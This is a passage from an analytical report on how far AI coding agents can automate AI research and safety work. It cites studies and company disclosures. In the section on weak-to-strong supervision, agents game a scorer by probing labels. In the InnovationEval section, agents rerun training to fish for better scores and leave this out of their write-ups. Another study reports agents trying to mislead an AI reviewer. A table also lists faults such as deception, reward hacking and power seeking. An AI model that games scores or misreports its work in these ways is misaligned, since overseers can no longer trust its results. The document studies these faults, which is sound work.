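The same value of *λ*/*β* can therefore produce acceleration or fading. The table shows how long later doublings of software would take if the first took a year, with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, so that *λ*/*β* is 1.5. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.55 for *α*, a value from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

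| Doubling of software | Labour alone matters (*α* = 1) | Experiments need fixed chips (*α* = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6th | 6 months | 15 months |
| 11th | 3 months | 19 months |
| *αλ*/*β* | 1.5 | 0.83 |

In the middle column, the doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Nothing real can do that, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point, but we can't tell from the equation when that happens.

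Progress can still be fast despite the fading. If the supply of chips grows steadily, software growth in the right-hand case eventually settles at a constant rate. With these numbers, that rate is nearly six times what the same growth in chips would support with a fixed number of human researchers. Automation could therefore make a large difference even if sceptics are right that there will be no explosion.

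### What the published estimates imply

Estimates of *λ*/*β* fall close to the dividing line of 1. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites work by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values imply acceleration if only labour matters. With a fixed supply of chips, they have to be multiplied by *α*. If *α* is 0.55, the range becomes 0.66 to 1.05, and only the very top of it implies acceleration.

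Even the higher estimates may be too high. Researchers estimate the ratio by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs, and some algorithms look better every year only because companies train larger models with them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks its effect is small, because companies probably compare each model with a recent one that was not much smaller. In his invented example, the correction lowers the measured annual gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. Even this cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, enough to lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the figures that would settle the matter.

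Cunningham and colleagues also tried to check whether AI progress is already feeding on itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For this to be happening, they calculated, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

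The gains so far look smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported producing four times as much with AI as without it, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, which would make the real figure even lower.

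But the 15 percent threshold assumes that *λ*/*β* is 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates would lower it to between 8 and 13 percent, and 9 percent would be enough at the low end of that range. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain from each point to grow as models improve. Their calculation is therefore a reason to doubt that AI progress had become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but a much weaker reason to think it won't become so later.

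### Kaplan's statement on algorithms and computing power

Both sides can find support in a December 2026 statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high. He added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

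The first half supports those who expect rapid automation. If better algorithms produce most of the gains, AI researchers could speed up progress without waiting for larger training runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew that conclusion on the same day, saying that progress might keep speeding up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

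The number of operations used to train a model leaves out the experiments that went into designing it. Anthropic could have trained its models with relatively few operations because it had first used a lot of computing power to find efficient training methods. Growth in research computing also supports the sceptics. Tadepalli argues that it accounts for so much of Anthropic's recent acceleration that less than half is due to AI itself. But he thinks the company had a reason to buy that computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, so the two causes are hard to separate.

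### Why the disagreement persists

Toner and colleagues found that both camps at the workshop could explain away evidence against their view. Participants who expected slow progress could point out that the models of 2025 struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected fast progress could answer that the models only lacked good software tools and would soon catch up. If the second group cited the growing share of tasks that agents could do, the first could reply that those were the easy ones. A bottleneck that hasn't appeared yet may not exist, or research may not have reached it.

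Better data from inside the companies would narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing, the sceptics are probably right that chips limit progress, and better coding agents will speed up AI progress mainly through the computing power that their sales help to buy.

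## The view that coding agents can improve safety as fast as capability

Coding agents can work on safety as well as capability. The same agent can write experiments to make a model better at mathematics or more honest, and an agent that builds a company's software can also search it for security flaws. On this view, safeguards can keep pace with faster research if companies assign enough agents to them. Anthropic similarly argues that to keep up with AI that helps build its successors, safety work will depend increasingly on automated research into alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend.

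### Where agents already help

The case for this view begins with a shortage of alignment researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents are much easier to add than researchers, and in principle a company could run thousands at once and do months of research in hours.

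Agents also find faults in ordinary software. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, before they reached users. This is useful because skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs. But the figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every change would score 100 percent. The test also doesn't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes, which matters more now that Claude writes most of the company's code.

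The security results are larger. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Software stays vulnerable until someone fixes the flaws, and Anthropic says that patching is now the slow step. Attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws, so the benefit depends on defenders fixing them first.

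Commercial use may also help by exposing faults while the harm they do is still small. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files once in every 100,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks will probably never see this, but customers who give it a million tasks will see it about ten times. They will complain, and the company can fix the fault before it trusts a later model with more important work.

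### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build AI that does research with people, instead of trying to remove people from research as soon as possible. They call this approach "co-improvement". People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together. They would also work together on safety methods and on the values that AI systems should follow.

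Weston and Foerster think this would be faster than full automation because people and AI are currently good at different things, and AI cannot yet improve itself alone. They think it would be safer because people could correct the direction at every step. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" in a way that ignores what people need.

They point out that AI got much better at coding because developers worked hard on coding in particular. Developers could do the same for research collaboration by building benchmarks and training data for it. The coding market may not give them much reason to, since many customers would rather hand over a task and come back when it is done.

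The paper offers no experiments to support the claim about speed, which gets weaker as agents improve. People can guide research only if they keep up with it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. If working with people becomes the slower option, safety will be the only reason for a company to choose it, and its rivals may not.

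### Weak models supervising strong ones

Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem that matters for the long-term control of AI: how can people supervise systems more capable than themselves? Researchers study this by letting a weak model play the part of the people. The weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. A good training method lets the student do better than its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

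(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a score of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6 percent of the time, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4 percent.

The study used small models, a teacher with about half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, each starting from a different, loosely worded research direction. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97 after 800 hours of combined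 work, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents, which could invent new methods while the researchers tuned old ones. The agents also worked about seven times as many hours, assuming the two researchers worked eight hours a day, or 112 hours in total. The study doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's, but at $22 an hour, agents may be worth using even if their hours are worth no more.

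The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring program, so some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Some also trained from many random starting points and kept whichever result happened to score best. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and concluded that researchers should test agents' ideas on entirely new data. When the team did this, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

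The result did not clearly transfer to a production-scale model. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that the one simple way they tried of asking for the larger model's judgement failed to draw out what it knew. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't work at full scale, but the study reports no successful attempt.

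### Ten measurable alignment failures

A second experiment covered more kinds of bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to reduce in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and testing them. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip.

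Each method's score combined three to five public benchmarks and was zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. A separate program rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The table shows what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed. The figures come from the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, which had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

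| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has privately judged false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
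| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

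For all ten faults, the top method improved on the original model's scores, both on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to raise and on a benchmark that they never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. It closed 67 percent of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10 percent for the best human idea, and 26 percent on sycophancy, compared with 12 percent.

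However, the researchers could not test an idea and improve it, which was a large handicap. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those failures. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers had about four ideas per fault. Even if the ideas were equally good, the best of 150 would usually look better than the best of four. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods and people refine the results.

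The test most relevant to future AI development was a smaller one, in which a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The version that Anthropic released closed 72 percent. This is better evidence than the April study provided that agents' safety work can help a leading model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same kind of audit score that Chen and colleagues then reported, and they did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

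Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The researchers warn that an agent more intent on high scores might hide its cheating better.

The two experiments gave different results on whether human guidance helps. In April, agents given different starting directions improved faster and finished higher than agents without them. In the later study, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. The later agents used a newer model and shared a survey of earlier research, which may have made human suggestions less useful. If this result holds up, it weakens Weston and Foerster's claim that working with people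 is faster, at least when people have already chosen the problem and how to score it.

### Work that no program can score

Both experiments gave agents a score to raise, but much safety research has no such score. A company cannot put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. The company has to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it can infer from that evidence about the model it wants to release.

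In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that automated research is most dangerous when it depends on this kind of judgement. They say even agents with no hidden goals could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

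Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its new model has a hidden goal, and ten research papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they may be worth no more than one paper, which would leave the risk at 33 percent. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer could approve every paper without noticing the one they have in common.

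If this argument is right, commercial use can also help only to a limited extent. Bowkis and colleagues accept that scientists usually correct their mistakes through repeated testing, but say that alignment lacks a safe way to do this, because a company might discover its error only after releasing a dangerous model. Customers can discover that an agent tends to delete files, but they are much less likely to find a fault that appears only when a model has unusual power, or one in a model that the company uses only for its own research.

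Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often people miss errors in agents' research, and they acknowledge that human research contains undetected errors too. Supporters of automation can also point to Wen and colleagues' argument that agents would free researchers to spend more time on questions of judgement. Wen and colleagues add that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help agents learn tasks that nobody can score directly. Such a solution would answer much of Bowkis and colleagues' objection, so the disappointing result on Sonnet 4 matters more than its half a point suggests.

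Even if all this works, safety may not improve as fast as capability. By Amdahl's law, agents that could instantly do half of safety research and 80 percent of capability research would make the first twice as fast and the second five times as fast. Nobody has measured these shares, but Bowkis and colleagues expect capability research to have more work that is easy to score. Chen and colleagues share the concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked for days.

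Anthropic is unsure whether alignment can be solved under full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the whole process of improving itself. The Decoder quotes the company as calling this "something we are least certain about".

### How much computing power goes to safety

Coding agents will help safety only as much as companies let them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety. It proposes tracking how companies spend their research money, among other measures.

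Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training leading models, so the share does not directly measure its total effort, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. The April experiment supports this caution because it cost only $18,000, while the company spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing.

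The caution will matter less as agents do more of the research. A large safety team of people can use few chips, but agents need chips to run as well as for their experiments, so a small share of computing power increasingly means a small share of the labour. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving computing power for safety and limiting the amount available to AI research agents.

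A single week also cannot show whether the share is rising or falling, and the company decides for itself what to count as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor figures like these. If they publish the safety share regularly, outsiders can see whether it grows as agents take over more of the research.

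## Does skill at coding carry over to research?

The three views differ most directly on whether a model that writes good code will also do good research. If it will, companies competing for coding customers are already training automated researchers. Otherwise, they could sell ever better coding agents and still depend on people to decide what to study and to notice when a result is wrong. Evaluators have tested models on both coding and research, and the models do much better at coding.

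### How METR measures a time horizon

People who expect rapid automation rely heavily on time horizons. The method, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, begins with people. METR gives tasks, mostly in software, to people with the relevant expertise and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The curve has the form

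probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50 percent. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1. The model then completes 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 25 percent of 36-hour tasks, so a company that needs 80 percent reliability should treat the model's horizon as 3 hours. The model may finish these tasks much sooner than a person would.

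The table gives METR's estimates for several leading models. The Claude figures come from Anthropic. The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press article that cites The Information.

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 12 hours |
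| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About one working week |

Time horizons once doubled about every seven months. More recently they have doubled about every four, and Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so if models can do a week's work in late 2026, their successors could do ten weeks' work in late 2027.

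### Why long time horizons are hard to measure

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that only 19 of the software tasks would take a person longer than that, and that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of those at least some of the time. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell how long a task would have to be for the model to fail half the time, so its estimate for Mythos Preview is only a minimum.

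Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR had to estimate how long the new tasks would take people, so errors in those estimates cause errors in the time horizon.

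Such errors can be large without changing the trend much. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value for a 40-hour estimate could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend could also be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they would be for an ordinary professional, and time horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

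Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

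The Claude models' time horizon in the table doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. The recent doublings probably reflect more real improvement than the earlier ones, because only the first year's progress included the easy stretch, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks.

### Judgement in METR's new tasks

In its update, METR also tested whether models can do work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

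The evaluation designs are getting better. METR described the best models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". But nobody can calculate a doubling time from these ratings, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar division in older data. Progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, all of which leaned towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It had not sped up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which sets unusual machine-learning problems. If training on checkable code improved research skills generally, progress on WeirdML V2 should have sped up too. But the researchers had only about a year of earlier WeirdML scores, so they could easily have missed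 a change.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic runs the same test whenever it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

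A company can't make its real training runs 52 times faster this way. As Anthropic points out, the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and engineers have usually removed most of the waste from code that runs on thousands of chips. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people covers only a working day, so it doesn't show how far a good engineer would get in a month. METR (2026) notes that most tests of agents on training algorithms have either no human comparison or one lasting only 8 or 40 hours.

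Public contests are a harder test, because people have already spent a long time improving the best entries. In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants train a small image classifier as quickly as they can. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the leading solution. They went back to an older one and mostly shortened its training schedule. Anthropic's later Fable model improved the leading solution.

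Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents for days on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. People had cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,600. No agent found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models. The models differed in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, as well as in how carefully they worked.

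These contests suggest that newer models can do more than tidy up inefficient code, but there is less evidence of this outside the contests. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that people were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before, but that discoveries of better optimisations had not sped up dramatically. METR could count only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reason to keep a faster training method secret.

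### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested its models' research judgement on 129 moments when its researchers went off course on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The moments came from sessions between January and March 2026. Each model saw only the work up to that point before proposing a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

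Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The company also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers went wrong in one decision out of five, a model whose suggestions were preferred 64 percent of the time in those cases and 20 percent of the time in the rest would be preferred about 29 percent of the time overall.

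The improvement over time is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, but it amounts to only about 17 extra wins out of 129. The judge also belongs to the same family as the models it judged, so it may be biased towards suggestions that resemble its own. The 127 strong moments show that it doesn't simply favour Claude over people, but they can't rule out a bias towards newer Claude models over older ones, which is the comparison used to measure the improvement.

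From the record of a session, the judge could see only where the researcher's choice led. Nobody tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to guess what would have happened. Anthropic could check these guesses by carrying out some of the suggestions.

The decisions in the study were also small. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such next steps. That describes fixing a crashing training run, but not deciding what a team should work on for the next quarter.

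### Inventing a training method

The clearest negative result comes from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI evaluation summarized in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry out a whole research project, from idea to final result. Agents had to beat a strong existing method by inventing a technique for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Epoch compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own past mistakes.

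Epoch tested Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had no internet access and computing time equivalent to running one AI chip for 3,000 hours, or about four months.

Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods it knew. Its technique also slowed training. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of Sol's work that followed the rules.

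Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of identical runs typically vary by about one point, the best of ten will be about one and a half points above the average, even though the method is the same. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. In their write-ups, both agents described mechanisms that had little effect as if they were important, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used.

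Owen and Bye aren't sure whether the agents were cheating or confused. Either way, someone had to check every result, which took away much of the benefit of handing the project to the agents.

Epoch also tested some newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble making a good idea work as well as finding one.

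This is only one task, and the comparison favors humans because SDPO is a success that its inventors thought worth publishing. Other researchers with the same computing power and goal might well have found nothing, so achieving 15 percent of SDPO's gain is not the same as having 15 percent of an ordinary researcher's ability. Owen and Bye also think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

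Other tests found similar weaknesses. Wu and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 for *InnovatorBench* (2026). The models showed promise on research tasks that were mostly coding, but had trouble designing algorithms, were impatient and managed their computing power badly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found in two case studies that success on narrow, checkable tasks did not extend to open-ended projects.

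### Real work at AI organisations

In November 2026 Epoch AI asked whether models could do its own staff's jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graders scored the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about using models to judge research.

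The two leading models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on this work, so benchmarks leave out something that matters to an employer. However, Epoch's tasks involve analysing and explaining AI, and an agent could do poorly at that and still be very good at training models.

OpenAI estimated how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without human help, a measure closer to the work of building AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

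On this evidence, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is at most a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, and finds that extrapolating METR's chart gives lengths 33 times those OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times those Google reports.

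Naam has to extrapolate METR's results from another index, which adds uncertainty. The 80 percent level is also sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15 percent of the jobs that staff hand to agents are impossible as described, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. METR can remove impossible tasks from its tests, but a company's staff can't always tell which tasks are impossible.

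Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than METR's chart implies. The EconoTimes figures suggest otherwise. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. The gap between benchmarks and real work may be large but fairly stable, in which case agents would make the same gains on real work some time later.

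Anthropic reports much higher success on its own work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic used another Claude to judge which sessions succeeded, and staff who know Claude's weaknesses may have handled some of the hardest problems themselves.

OpenAI's results also don't divide neatly into coding and judgement. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at a difficult coding task, writing the software that runs finished models for users. Some of what holds agents back in AI research is therefore engineering that they can't yet do well.

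### Why agents succeed at one task and fail at another

The results of Anthropic's speed-up test and InnovationEval seem to conflict. In April, models far exceeded what a person achieves in a working day at one kind of AI research, but a few months later models from the same family contributed nothing at another kind. Having checkable answers can't fully explain the difference, because a program could calculate the score in both tests.

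The time each attempt takes probably matters more. An agent can reliably check whether its code runs faster by timing it, but to test a new training method it has to train a model and compare it with others, and a small difference may be due to chance. If a fair test takes 30 of the 3,000 hours, the agent gets only 100 attempts and has to choose them well. In the automated alignment experiments, where agents did beat researchers' methods, an attempt could take as little as half an hour.

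The starting point matters too. Inefficient code can be improved in many ways that an experienced engineer would recognise, so an agent that has read a great deal of code can find them one after another. In InnovationEval, the existing method was already strong, and the obvious improvements had already been made.

On this reading, coding skill carries over well to research that works like debugging, with frequent and reliable feedback, but less well when experiments are slow, noisy and expensive. Much of the work on the largest models is of the slower kind, because nobody can run thousands of full training runs to find the best one. Agents could still help by finding small, quick experiments that predict the result of a large one, but choosing those experiments requires the judgement that agents lacked in the tests.

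None of this shows what causes research skill to improve. Newer models are better at both coding and research, but they also have more computing power, better data and more training on many other subjects. A direct test would give one of two copies of a model much more coding practice, then compare the two on a task like InnovationEval. AI companies could run this test, and it would show whether competition for coding customers is itself producing models that are better at research.

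### Consequences for the three views

The speed-up test and the growth in time horizons are the best support for the view that automation will come quickly. Its supporters can accept that agents are poor inventors, because they think progress is mostly incremental work. InnovationEval challenges this argument, because SDPO, a useful improvement to one stage of training, looks much more like the incremental progress Clark describes than like a breakthrough such as the transformer. If agents can't find improvements of this size, people will have to supply more than the occasional big idea.

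Sceptics expected this result, but it should worry them that part of the failure was in execution. Agents that knew about SDPO still couldn't reproduce its full benefit. Companies have been very good at fixing failures of this kind, and customers for coding agents pay them to do it. Sceptics who think research taste will be the lasting obstacle also have to explain why scores on the available measures of judgement, which are weak, have been rising.

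The evidence weighs most heavily against the view that agents can improve safety as fast as capability. Designing evaluations is safety work, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. An agent that overstates how well a new safeguard works could persuade a company to release a dangerous model, which is worse than the wasted money that results from overstating the benefits of a new training method. Agents can already do a lot of safety work when people choose the measure and check the results, but they are currently better at speeding up training code than at working out how to test the model it produces.

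## How much is AI speeding up research inside the companies?

Tests such as InnovationEval show what agents can do on tasks that evaluators set, but outsiders depend on company disclosures to learn how much agents speed up real research. Those disclosures cover four different quantities: how much code a company produces, what share of its work AI does, how much each researcher gets done, and how fast its models improve. Suppose agents let a team write ten times as much code, but half of it is for tools nobody needs and every experiment still takes a week. The researchers may get twice as much done, and their models may improve only a little faster.

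### Code produced

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the four years before 2025. According to METR's Kwa (2026), it reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times the next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the release of Claude Code in February 2025.

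If Claude's share were exactly 80 percent, engineers would be writing 1.6 times as much code themselves as in 2024. That seems unlikely when leading engineers say they have stopped writing code by hand, so Claude's share is probably well above 80 percent.

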